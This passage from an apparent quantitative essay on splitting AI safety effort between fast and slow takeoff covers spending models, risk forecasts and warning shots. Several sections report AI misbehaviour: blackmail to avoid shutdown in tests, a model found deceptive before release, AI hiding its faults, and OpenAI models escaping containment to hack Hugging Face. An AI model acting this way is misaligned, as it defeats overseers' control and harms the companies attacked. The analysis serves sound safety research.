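where x₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance and l is the steepness. For every possible arrival year, the model multiplies this chance by the probability that AGI arrives then, and discounts the result by 2% a year, mainly for other catastrophes. It then searches for the spending schedule with the highest total. (An optional period of warning just before arrival is switched off in these results, and a later extension varies nearly all the inputs at once.)

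Cook and Corlouer define difficulty by the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately and by how steeply the chance of success rises with preparedness. The last two columns below follow from those two numbers. Preparedness has no natural unit, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful.

| Difficulty | Chance of success at once | Steepness | Extra preparedness for an even chance | Gain from the first unit |
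|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 5.5 | 3.8 points |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 22 | 0.9 points |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 64 | 0.2 points |

"Hard" means both a lower starting point and a flatter curve, so the results can't show which matters more. The next table gives the average share of capital the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
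|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6% or 8% | 5%, 6.5% or 9% |

Cook and Corlouer's text gives slightly different spending figures in different places for hard alignment with a distant arrival. All are below the figures for medium difficulty, so recommended spending is clearly lower when alignment is hard, but they don't establish whether moving the median from 2040 to 2050 raises or lowers it. This matters little because, with a 2050 median and hard alignment, the best schedule beat spending a constant 4% a year by only 1.55%.

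Pessimism about alignment raises spending if AGI is near and lowers it if AGI is far off. This is probably because a pessimistic funder needs much more preparedness before success becomes likely. If AGI is near, savings have no time to grow and are useless to the funder once it arrives, so the only way to raise the chance of success substantially is to spend quickly. If AGI is decades away, capital that starts out growing at 20% a year can pay for a much bigger effort later. If alignment is easy, the funder has less reason to rush or wait, because the chance of success is already 25% and rises quickly with preparedness.

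They also varied the starting capital from their default of $4 billion, which shows directly how money affects the score. The score is the chance of success after discounting, and the last column is the average gain since the row above.

| Starting capital | Score | Points gained per extra $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 3.1% | |
| $40 million | 4.4% | 36 |
| $400 million | 9.2% | 13 |
| $2 billion | 21.9% | 8 |
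| $4 billion | 31.7% | 5 |
| $6 billion | 38.6% | 3 |
| $40 billion | 66.8% | 0.8 |

Each tenfold increase in capital adds more than the one before (1.3 points, then 4.8, 22.5 and 35.1), as on the lower part of an S-curve. Although the curve is S-shaped in preparedness, returns to each year's spending diminish so steeply that each extra dollar adds less than the last. In this model at least, the 2014 reply about the left of the curve is right.

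### Betting on a late or an early arrival

According to the 2014 argument, work should go to the scenario with the least time before AGI. Cook and Corlouer found that saving money for scenarios where AGI comes late is only occasionally the better strategy. A pessimist might prefer to save because they think nobody can do much if AGI comes soon. But for saving to be better, the chance of success must be very low now and rise steeply at a level of preparedness that the funder can reach within a few decades. The discount rate must also be low, and influence must either stay affordable or not matter much.

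Their example assumes a median arrival of 2030, a discount rate of 0.5% and research that can largely replace influence. The chance of success is 0.1% if AGI arrives immediately, and the curve relating preparedness to success has a steepness of 0.1. Reaching a 50% chance then takes about 69 units of preparedness, hardly more than in the standard hard case. But the first unit adds only 0.01 percentage points, a twentieth of what it adds in that case, while units near the middle of the curve add twice as much as they do there. Nearly all the benefit comes after a long build-up of preparedness, so the funder should save for the worlds that leave time to complete it. If even that build-up wouldn't reach the steep part of the curve, saving for it makes no sense and a steadier rate of spending is better.

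The opposite strategy is to spend heavily now even though AGI is probably distant. A high discount rate trivially justifies this. It can also make sense when research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence either will soon become expensive or fades quickly. Their example is a median AGI arrival date of 2050 with medium difficulty. They wanted more people to look into this case because the chance to buy influence early doesn't last.

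The dates and budgets are out of date. When Cook and Corlouer wrote in October 2022, the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus was 2040, and they estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year on AI risk. Their $4 billion figure assumed that about 15% of the effective altruism movement's money would go to AI safety. More than half of that money was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. With a 2030 median, a funder had eight years to spend in 2022 and has four today, and so shouldn't copy the 25–35% from the first column.

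The directions of the model's results are more useful than the percentages, but they also have limits. The model has about 40 inputs, and its solver doesn't always find the best schedule. It mostly leaves out safety research funded by others, which Cook and Corlouer expected to be its biggest weakness. It also has no variable for takeoff speed, so it can't give a split between fast and slow takeoff. Its results do support the view that pessimism has no fixed effect on allocation, because the effect depends on whether the steep part of the curve is within reach.

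### How hard people now think alignment is

Opinions on whether alignment will succeed have diverged since 2025, and some have become much more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, even assuming no further progress on alignment. A month earlier, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job, seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Training on human text seems to have given models a fair grasp of human values, and AI progress has been gradual enough for developers to learn from failures and try again.

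Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, set out the evidence in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. Anthropic has one AI agent try to provoke misbehaviour from a model and a second AI judge the result. By this measure, its models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved as well. Simple additions to the training data almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which had included blackmail to avoid shutdown. Leike calls the measure very imperfect. Models sometimes notice that they are being tested, although Anthropic's best guess is that this explains little of the improvement.

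Leike still regards the central problem as unsolved. Current methods rely on people being able to read and understand what models do. Leike plans to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, then have it work out how to align its successors. One reader objects that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model may all make the same ones. Leike also warns that AI research might speed up so much that little time remains, which is a reason to think alignment is less likely to succeed in a fast takeoff. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from another internal Anthropic document, likewise rates most current models as pretty well aligned.

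Events later in 2026 were less reassuring. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. Optimists would hope for tests to catch such a model before release, but training had still produced it. In December 2025, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell thought safe AI was possible but unlikely without regulation. He has since said that alignment might be impossible.

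Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of "doom", which can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or loss of control over society. The highest estimate in its range is from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) reports an estimate by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, though Franzen is more worried about people using AI against other people. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) is for takeover by AI. The last column below counts any outcome short of the named disaster as success.

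| Forecaster | Event | Probability | s(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple, before January 2026 | Extinction | 40–50% | 0.24–0.25 |
| Dalrymple, since January 2026 | Extinction | 5–8% | 0.05–0.07 |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction within a decade | over 10% | 0.09 at 10% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, in Transformer | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | 0.19 |
| Greenblatt, October 2025 | Takeover, with a small safety effort in each company | about 45% | 0.25 |
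| Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies | about 50% | 0.25 |
| Yampolskiy, in Axios | Doom | at least 99% | 0.01 or less |

Amodei's risk estimate is half of Irving's, but the slopes differ by only a quarter. Dalrymple's change of mind cuts the slope to about a quarter of what it was, which would be a good reason to move some effort elsewhere. Other forecasts of AI harm don't belong in the table. In a mid-2026 survey reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, but AI could still end up aligned after such an event.

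The split between fast and slow takeoff depends on the chance of success in each scenario, so even a precise overall figure wouldn't determine it. When p is 20%, the pessimist's chances of 10% for fast takeoff and 60% for slow average to 50%, which matches Irving's estimate, and the fast side gets 9 units. Chances of 30% and 55% also average to 50%, but the fast side gets 18. Hardly any forecasters state the two chances separately.

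Greenblatt's estimates come closest to a curve, though they relate takeover risk to political will, not takeoff speed. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to implement safety measures, and Plan A as a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. Greenblatt puts the risk at 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, about 45% under Plan D, and about 7% under Plan A. Going from E to D multiplies the odds of success by 3.7 and adds 30 percentage points to its probability. Going from D to A multiplies the odds by 11 but adds only 38 points, because the curve flattens near the top. Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plan D and the somewhat better-supported Plan C, which fits a curve that is steepest around an even chance of success.

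Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates relate more directly to the speed of AI development. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he said that alignment is probably solvable but not in three months, partly because a misaligned AI could hide its faults until it was too late to correct them. He thinks that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people. Even with a verified US–China deal and about a decade of slower development, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

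If current conditions represent a fast takeoff and the deal represents a slow one, alignment has a less than 50% chance of success in the first case and about an 85% chance in the second. The match is loose because the deal would include much more than extra time. The split also depends on how far below 50% the first chance is. At p = 20%, the fast takeoff would get 32 of the invented field's 100 units if its chance of success were 40%, and 15 if it were 10%.

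## The size of warning shots and the response to them

A slow takeoff leaves time for something alarming to happen and for people outside the field to act on it. If they do, the invented field's current work may be worth much less or much more than its members expected.

An allocation model needs separate estimates of how likely a warning shot is to occur early enough to matter, how large it would be, and how likely it is to lead to useful action. If a timely warning shot has a 75% chance of occurring and a two-thirds chance of leading to useful action, the chance of a useful response is their product, 50%. Someone who swaps the two numbers should choose the same split, despite disagreeing about both. The size of the event affects the split less directly, by changing the chance that people act and how much work they then do.

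### When later effort replaces today's work

In the running example, a 20% chance of a fast takeoff and an L of 3 give the fast side 43 of the 100 units. Suppose that a slow takeoff has a 50% chance of a warning shot that multiplies the total work on that side by ten, and that the newcomers do the same kind of work the field is doing now. (As with other later work, L must leave this surge out.) With logarithmic returns, a unit of today's work is worth a tenth as much if the surge comes and keeps its full value if it doesn't. If q is the chance of a useful response and k is the multiple, the value of today's slow-takeoff work changes by a factor of

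(1 − q) + q/k = 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55

The weight ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.75/0.55 = 1.36, and the fast side's share rises from 43 units to 58.

| Chance of a useful response | Work triples | Work grows tenfold | Work grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 50% | 53 | 58 | 60 |
| 90% | 65 | 80 | 87 |

If the chance of a response is 50%, increasing the surge from tenfold to a hundredfold moves the share by only 2 units. This is because today's work keeps its full value in the half of cases where nobody responds, and those cases already supply nearly all of its expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's figure of "hundreds of times" therefore doesn't need to be very precise unless a response is close to certain. The chance of a response matters far more. With a tenfold surge, raising that chance from 50% to 90% moves the share from 58 to 80.

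In these figures, the discount is a fixed factor. If the surge is instead a fixed 514 units of outside work, nine times what the field would otherwise spend on the slow side, the result is still 58 units at a 50% chance but 86 at a 90% chance.

A late warning shot also increases total work by less than the peak rate suggests. If work in a four-year takeoff continues at its normal rate for three years and then rises to ten times that rate in the last, the total is only 3.25 times what it would have been. With a 50% chance of response, the fast side then gets 53 units instead of 58. Newcomers may also need most of that last year to learn the subject.

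This assumes that the surge in safety work happens only in a slow takeoff. If a warning shot comes before any takeoff begins, the extra work happens in both scenarios. If the same tenfold response is equally likely in each, the two discounts cancel and the share returns to 43%. If the chance of that response is 30% for a fast takeoff and 50% for a slow one, the best split is almost exactly even.

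### When later effort uses today's work

The newcomers might instead need what the field is preparing now, such as draft laws, emergency procedures or tested safety methods. If a surge has a 50% chance of happening and would make that work worth five times as much, the factor is 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 3, so the weight ratio falls to 0.25 and the fast side's share falls to 20 units.

The same warning shot can therefore move the fast side's share up by 15 units or down by 23. A field that mistakes one effect for the other, and gives the fast side 58 units when 20 is right, does as badly as if it had chosen the right split and wasted 26% of its budget. The opposite mistake is equivalent to wasting 29%. Both losses are larger than the 19% lost by planning for a 20% chance of a fast takeoff when 50% is right. Planning for a tenfold surge when a hundredfold one is coming loses only about 0.1%.

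Most slow-takeoff programmes probably contain both replaceable research and reusable plans. Suppose the two would be equally valuable without a warning shot, and each has its own logarithmic returns. The field would then give 43 units to the fast takeoff and about 29 to each kind of slow-takeoff work. A 50% chance of a surge changes those figures to 30 for the fast takeoff, 11 for replaceable research and 59 for plans. Fifty-nine units is surely too many, because repeated drafts of the same emergency law add little, and returns to planning probably fall faster than a logarithmic curve implies. Even so, expecting a warning shot seems to be a stronger reason to change the kind of slow-takeoff work the field does than to change the amount.

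### A fire alarm in the spending model

Cook and Corlouer's single-funder spending model has an optional feature, which they call a fire alarm, that resembles the second effect. When the alarm sounds, the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend part of the remaining money before then.

If the funder has six months' notice and can spend 10% of its money, it gets 36% more utility (the discounted chance of success) than with no alarm. With a year's notice and 20% of the money, the gain is 56%. Those gains would raise the model's default score from about 32% to roughly 43% and 49%. Increasing the starting capital from $4 billion to $6 billion raises the score less, to 38.6%. The second case has both longer notice and more spendable money than the first, so these results don't show which helps more.

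The alarm also increases the recommended spending in the early years, even though a funder who can count on a warning might be expected to save for it. Cook and Corlouer call this result "perhaps unexpected". It is probably because money spent early adds more to research during the alarm than money saved for it. In the model's inputs, doubling research spending during the alarm yields only about 3.5% more research, compared with 23% more in ordinary times, because panic and secrecy may waste effort and few people will have access to the systems that matter. Doubling the research done beforehand, however, makes research during the alarm about 23% more productive.

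Their later simulation, which varies nearly all the inputs at once, suggests the opposite. It includes an alarm, and according to its notes, removing the alarm would probably raise the recommended spending rate. The simulation assumes that money spent during the alarm achieves as much as money spent before it, which is a good reason to keep some in reserve. So an alarm can justify either early spending or saving, depending on how much last-minute spending can achieve.

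The 36% and 56% apply to an alarm that always sounds, is never false, and brings in no new donors, so they aren't estimates of what a warning shot is worth. The six months comes from a guess at how far a less cautious lab would be behind a leading one that was holding back a dangerous system, with a 90% range from one month to two years. Cook and Corlouer suggest using the alarm period to represent a slow takeoff, when help from AI tools would make returns to research high. Money spent during the alarm would then achieve more, and the argument for saving would be stronger.

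### Will a warning shot come, and will it help?

In 2023, the forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, held a workshop for forecasters and AI specialists. The median forecast was an 80% chance of a "moderate AI catastrophe" by 2030. The bar was low, since any disaster counted if it drew a public statement of concern from a head of state or senior minister in one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Participants put the chance that the United States would restrict the computing power used in training by 2025 at 10%, rising to 30% if such a disaster came first. Five or six people answered a typical question.

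If the 20-point difference measures how often a disaster causes action, the chance of a useful response is about 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%. A 16% chance of a tenfold surge would move the fast side's share only from 43 to 47 units. The calculation is crude because the two forecasts have different deadlines and a limit on computing power isn't the same as more safety work. But it suggests that someone can be confident a warning shot will occur and still have little reason to change the split.

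McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) collected more detailed forecasts in *Conditional Trees*. They asked two groups, superforecasters and experts, how particular events would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters began at 0.25% on average, and the experts, who were chosen partly because they were worried about AI, began at about 17%. The table gives the average probability of each event and, in brackets, the average factor by which it would multiply a person's estimate of extinction.

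| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from voting, moving freely, or using their money or the internet | 16% (13 times) | 37% (1.9 times) |
| By 2030, developers or experts conclude after a costly incident that a top lab's AI behaved deceptively | 32% (3.2 times) | 66% (1.1 times) |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 38% (2.4 times) | 54% (1.4 times) |
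| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk | 6% (23 times) | not asked |

Seven or eight superforecasters and five experts answered these questions, and single answers dominate some of the averages. One superforecaster gave the first event a 0.5% chance but thought it would raise the risk of extinction a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. On average, the others thought it would leave the risk about the same (a multiple of about 1). No question was more informative than another by a statistically significant margin.

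Every event in the table raises the average estimate, but warning shots could still help, because each multiple combines two effects. An incident is evidence that AI is dangerous, which raises the estimate, and it may cause people to act, which lowers it. The experts' multiple of 1.1 for deceptive AI could mean that they expected both effects to be small or both to be large. An allocation model needs an estimate of the second effect alone, which these forecasts can't provide.

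The kind of event may matter too. In a separate 2023 project with 22 participants, the Forecasting Research Institute found that one of the main sources of disagreement between people worried about extinction and sceptics was how adequately society will respond to dangerous AI. The worried group overlapped heavily with the experts in the table, yet it gave a lower chance of catastrophe if there were escalating warning shots that killed many people or did great damage. The group may have expected governments to act on mass deaths but not on lost voting rights, or a different handful of people may have answered.

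*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the pessimistic case. It argues that an AI able to defeat humanity won't make a clumsy attempt first, so any warning shot will come from a much weaker system. People may then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. The supplement also says that early signs of misbehaviour met with a "collective shrug", partly because they occurred in contrived laboratory tests.

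The public might also fail to notice a warning shot. Investigators might never establish that AI had helped to create a pandemic, and a long series of incidents, each slightly worse than the last, might never produce a moment of alarm. Even a technically serious attack can get little attention. A 2015 cyberattack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside security circles. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, never reached the pipeline's controls, yet it caused queues for petrol and prompted a White House response. In an allocation model, the size of a warning shot may therefore depend more on how much it disrupts ordinary life than on how close it came to catastrophe.

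Some people, however, think that no catastrophe is needed to prompt a response. Public concern has grown quickly without one, and job losses could add to the pressure. Politicians could also wait for most past disasters before acting because their own lives weren't at stake, whereas a single AI failure could kill them along with everyone else. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one. This argument assumes that politicians will come to believe the danger is real, which warning shots are supposed to help with. If the argument is right, though, much of the response could come before either a fast or a slow takeoff, which would make the response a weaker reason to favour the fast side.

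Both camps have reason to prepare. *Will there be warning shots?* points out that the United States responded to the September 11 attacks by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials already wanted to do. COVID didn't lead to a ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory leak was a possible cause. These are two hand-picked cases, and Iraq also shows that a prepared plan may not be a good response to the event. But they suggest that what people have prepared can matter more than the size of the shock.

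Nobody has measured how much preparation adds, so the fivefold figure in the running example is only an illustration. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how a warning shot can "translate into useful changes". It also calls for emergency plans for AI projects and the US government, and for historical studies of which reactions to past shocks led to effective change.

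### What the incidents of summer 2026 show

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, disclosed in July 2026, is the best evidence so far on warning shots. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences. Many people called it a warning shot.

The attack on Hugging Face passed some of the tests that sceptics set. It was sudden, it hit a real company, and nobody could deny that AI was responsible. But that last point depended on OpenAI disclosing that its models were involved. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were behind it, and the cause might have stayed unclear if OpenAI had kept quiet.

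Politicians reacted quickly. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the White House was following the case. Congress was still looking into it seven weeks later. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an investigation by the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who sent OpenAI's chief executive 16 questions. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that members of both parties were demanding information. The White House task force also instructed that incidents be disclosed immediately. Politicians therefore did respond to the event, even though it did little lasting damage.

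It is much less clear whether any of this counts as useful action for the purposes of an allocation model. Questions from senators take up some of OpenAI's time, but they make AI safer only if they lead to better rules, security or research. A tenfold surge in useful action would appear in safety budgets, hiring or binding requirements. Disclosure rules are a small step in that direction, mainly because they make the next warning shot easier to notice.

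Whether the episode counts as a success or a failure makes a moderate difference to the split. Suppose someone initially considered every rate of useful response to warning shots, from 0% to 100%, equally likely. One success would move their average estimate from 50% to 67%, and one failure would move it to 33%. If a warning shot is certain in a slow takeoff and a useful response brings a tenfold surge of replaceable work, the fast side should get 65 units after a success and 52 after a failure. Counting each of the summer's incidents as a separate success would make the estimate too high, because politicians were reacting to all of them at once.

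Later incidents may not get the same reaction as the first. Rowe (2026), in *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*, quotes OpenAI as expecting such attacks "to become more commonplace". Repetition could build pressure for regulation, or it could make break-ins by AI seem as ordinary as other cybercrime. Reactions to later incidents will be better evidence of the effect of repetition than the reaction to the first.

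The summer's events also came before any takeoff, so even a strong response to them wouldn't justify moving the fast side's share all the way from 43 units to 58. The full move would require evidence about how people respond once a takeoff has begun, when they may depend on the AI systems they would need to restrain.

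## Varying all inputs together and pricing better estimates

A fast takeoff could be highly probable and work on it could also have unusually high leverage, and the effects of the two on the split don't just add. Suppose the invented field is 90% sure that p is between 10% and 50%, and 90% sure that L is between 1/3 and 10. At the middle values (p = 25% and L = 1.8), the fast takeoff should get 38 of the 100 units. Changing p alone moves its share between 17 and 65 units, and changing L alone moves it between 10 and 77. Moving both from the low end of their ranges to the high end raises the share from 4 units to 91.

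### What testing one input at a time misses

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, illustrate the problem with a cube whose sides are the ranges of three inputs. A modeller who starts at the centre and changes one input at a time stays within the sphere that just touches the cube's faces, which fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills 0.25% of the space. The corners, where several inputs are extreme at once, go untested. Saltelli and colleagues also reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that 42% failed to explore their inputs properly.

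A recent model of AI takeoff shows how misleading this kind of test could be. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without extra computing power or human researchers. For that to happen, AI has to take over research tasks quickly enough (capability), and research output per unit of computing power on those tasks has to grow quickly enough (efficiency). Tadepalli expresses each condition as a ratio that must be above 1, with central estimates of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency.

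The capability ratio depends on five inputs. Moving any one of them to the worst end of its range still leaves the ratio at about 1.35 or higher, but when Tadepalli varied all the inputs together, the ratio was below 1 in 15% of cases. Two bad values are enough to push it that low. If much of AI research consists of very long tasks, and fast progress on some tasks can't make up for slow progress on others, the ratio drops to about 0.5.

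Inputs can also be correlated, as early arrival and fast takeoff are in the AI Futures Project's December model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes this partly to inputs that make automation more powerful both before and after AI masters coding. But the model also has a built-in correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at research taste, so part of the link between early arrival and fast takeoff is assumed. Someone who accepts that link can't make the arrival date earlier without also changing p.

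### Simulating every input at once

Monte Carlo simulation deals with both problems. A computer draws a value for every uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The draws can include correlations if the modeller has some idea how strong they are.

For the invented field, suppose the logarithm of L and the log-odds of p follow independent bell curves that match the two ranges. The fast side's share then falls between 7 and 82 units in 90% of draws. Saltelli and colleagues would call this an uncertainty analysis, because it measures how uncertain the answer is. A sensitivity analysis traces that uncertainty to particular inputs, and they complain that modellers often confuse the two. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* has separate reports for them, one on 10,000 simulations and one on which inputs matter most, though it describes the second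 as superficial.

A common measure for the second job is the first-order Sobol index. It gives the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if somebody learned one input exactly:

S = Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y)

Here y is the output, x is the input, and E[y | x] is the average output once x is known.

The logarithm of the weight ratio, ln w, is the sum of ln L, where L is leverage, and the log-odds of p, the probability of a fast takeoff. The range for ln L is 3.40 wide (from ln 1/3 to ln 10), and the range for the log-odds is 2.20 wide (from ln 1/9 to ln 1). The variances are proportional to the squares of these widths, 11.6 and 4.8. Leverage therefore accounts for 11.6/16.4, or about 71%, of the variance in ln w, and p accounts for the other 29%.

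People argue more about p, but L accounts for more of the variance on these ranges. However, this result depends as much on the ranges as on the world. If new evidence narrowed L to between 1 and 5, its share of the variance would fall to 35%.

Tadepalli calculated the same indices from 200,000 draws, and both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of them. Learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs. For example, if efficiency progress is very slow, there is no explosion whatever the values of the other inputs. The AI Futures Project's timelines rely heavily on the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, but that growth accounts for almost none of the variance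 by itself.

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The data are noisy and describe past AI development, and the model omits the possibility that a shortage of computing power for training or experiments prevents an explosion.

Sobol indices are harder to interpret when inputs are correlated, as Iooss and Prieur (2017) explain in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*. Suppose an early arrival would raise both p and L, giving them a correlation of 0.5 on the log scales. The 90% range for the fast side's share would widen to 5–88 units. Learning L would now remove 85% of the variance in ln w, and learning p would remove 64%, because each is also evidence about the other. These figures add up to 149%, so they can't be separate shares of the variance.

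Iooss and Prieur recommend Shapley effects, which use a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among partners. These effects are never negative and always add up to 100%. Here, they attribute 61% of the variance to L and 39% to p. But a field choosing one study to fund should still use the 85% and 64% figures, because the overlap is part of what it would learn.

### When an average is enough

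A field that makes its choice once doesn't need a simulation. Expected value is linear in p, so the mean is enough, such as 35% if 20% and 50% are equally likely. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, uses the example of nuclear power plants to make the general argument that anyone who has to decide without further information should use the mean of the probabilities they consider possible, not the median.

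The spread matters when an event can happen more than once. Suppose two warning shots are coming. Someone who is sure that half of all warning shots lead to useful action should put the chance that both will at 25%. Someone who thinks every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely should put it at 33%, because a response to the first would be evidence that people will respond to the second. Takeoff happens only once, so this doesn't apply to p.

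The mean also works for leverage, but because L is a ratio, this holds only if the doubt is about leverage in the fast scenario. For the invented field's ranges, the median of L is 1.8 and the mean is 3.1. Using means for both p and L gives the fast takeoff 53 units, compared with 38 using medians. If the doubt is all about leverage in the slow scenario, the field should average 1/L instead, which is equivalent to an L of 1.1 and gives the fast takeoff 28 units. If the doubt is divided equally between the two scenarios, the fast takeoff gets 40 units. A forecaster's range for L is therefore not enough to set the split, since the fast takeoff's allocation can differ by up to 25 units depending on which scenario the doubt is about.

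Averaging p and L separately is also unreliable when the two are correlated. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive early or late. If it arrives early, p is 30% and L is 5, and if it arrives late, p is 10% and L is 1. The formula uses the average of p × L, which is 0.8, so the fast takeoff should get 50 units. Multiplying the separate averages, 20% and 3, gives 0.6, which would assign it only 43. If L were instead 1 for early arrival and 5 for late arrival, the right allocation would be 33 units.

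Expected value isn't linear in resources or difficulty, so the best split depends on their whole distributions, not just their means. Suppose p is 20%, L is 3, and other people will later add work on the slow takeoff only. If they will certainly add 100 units, the field should give the fast takeoff 86 of its own units. If they are equally likely to add nothing or 200 units, the mean is the same, but the fast takeoff should get only 56, because the slow takeoff would be badly neglected if the extra work never came.

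Difficulty can make an even bigger difference. If solving a problem certainly takes 60 units, spending 43 achieves nothing. If it is equally likely to take 20 or 100 units, the average is still 60, but spending 43 gives a 50% chance of solving it.

### The spending model with uncertain inputs

In Cook and Corlouer's model of a single funder, the recommended spending rate for the first decade ranged from about 5% to 35% of capital a year, depending on the point estimates. Cook later gave nearly every input a range and looked for the schedules that did best on average across all draws from those ranges. (Minimax regret would instead mean choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest.) If the funder spends the same share of capital every year, the best rate is 4–6%. If the rate can change once, in 2030, the best schedule is about 8% a year until then and about 6% afterwards.

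Doubt about the inputs is one reason these rates are lower. Another is that the rates are fixed, so they have to suit both early and late arrivals of AGI, whereas the original schedules could start high and fall later. If capital grows by 8.5% a year and the funder spends 35% of it every year, only about 3% of the original sum is left after a decade, which would be disastrous if AGI then took another ten years. The fire alarm in the simulation also favours saving.

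Cook describes the results as preliminary because they use few samples. One reader who skimmed the underlying model also warned that its mistakes were large enough to make the quantitative conclusions unreliable. The advice to spend faster is more reliable than the exact rates, since even 4% is above the 3% that Cook and Corlouer gave as the maximum funders were then spending. However, a funder who was unsure about nearly everything would have spent several times too fast by following only the column for a 2030 arrival.

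### The cost of a wrong split

A wide range of recommended splits doesn't tell the field how much it stands to lose by choosing badly. With logarithmic returns, a short formula does. Let r be the right share for the fast takeoff and c the share the field chooses. Dividing the expected value by its total weight, pL + (1 − p), turns it into

r × ln(F) + (1 − r) × ln(S)

The field does best with F = 100r and S = 100(1 − r). If it chooses F = 100c and S = 100(1 − c) instead, the 100s cancel when we subtract one value from the other, and the cost is

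r × ln(r/c) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − c))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. Wasting a fraction f of the budget produces a loss of −ln(1 − f), so any loss D is equivalent to wasting 1 − e^(−D) of the budget.

| Right share | Chosen share | Cost | Equivalent waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 0.01 | 1% |
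| 25% | 43% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 75% | 43% | 0.21 | 19% |
| 75% | 25% | 0.55 | 42% |
| 43% | 1% | 1.30 | 73% |

For small errors, the loss is roughly the square of the error divided by 2r(1 − r), so halving an error cuts the loss to a quarter. When L is 3, planning for p = 20% when 25% is right gives a loss of 0.01. If 50% is right, the error in p is six times as large and the loss is about twenty times as large.

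The most wasteful mistake is to leave almost nothing for a scenario that turns out to deserve a lot. Logarithmic returns exaggerate that loss, but the loss isn't necessarily smaller when returns fall more slowly, because the recommended splits are then more extreme. With h = 0.6, planning for p = 20% when 50% is right is equivalent to wasting 37% of the budget instead of 19%.

### What a better estimate is worth

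The same formula can estimate how much a better forecast is worth. Suppose the invented field thinks p is equally likely to be 20% or 50%, L is 3, and a study could settle which is right. Without the study, the field should use the mean, 35%, and give the fast takeoff 62 units. The resulting loss is 0.07 if p is really 20% and 0.04 if it is really 50%. The second case counts for more in the average because more is at stake, with a total weight of 2.0 instead of 1.4. The weighted average loss is 0.053, so the field should spend up to about 5 of its 100 units on the study.

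A weaker study, which would move p from 35% only to 30% or 40%, is worth about 0.6 units. Before seeing either study's result, the field expects no change in p on average, so the value comes from the chance of a large change in either direction.

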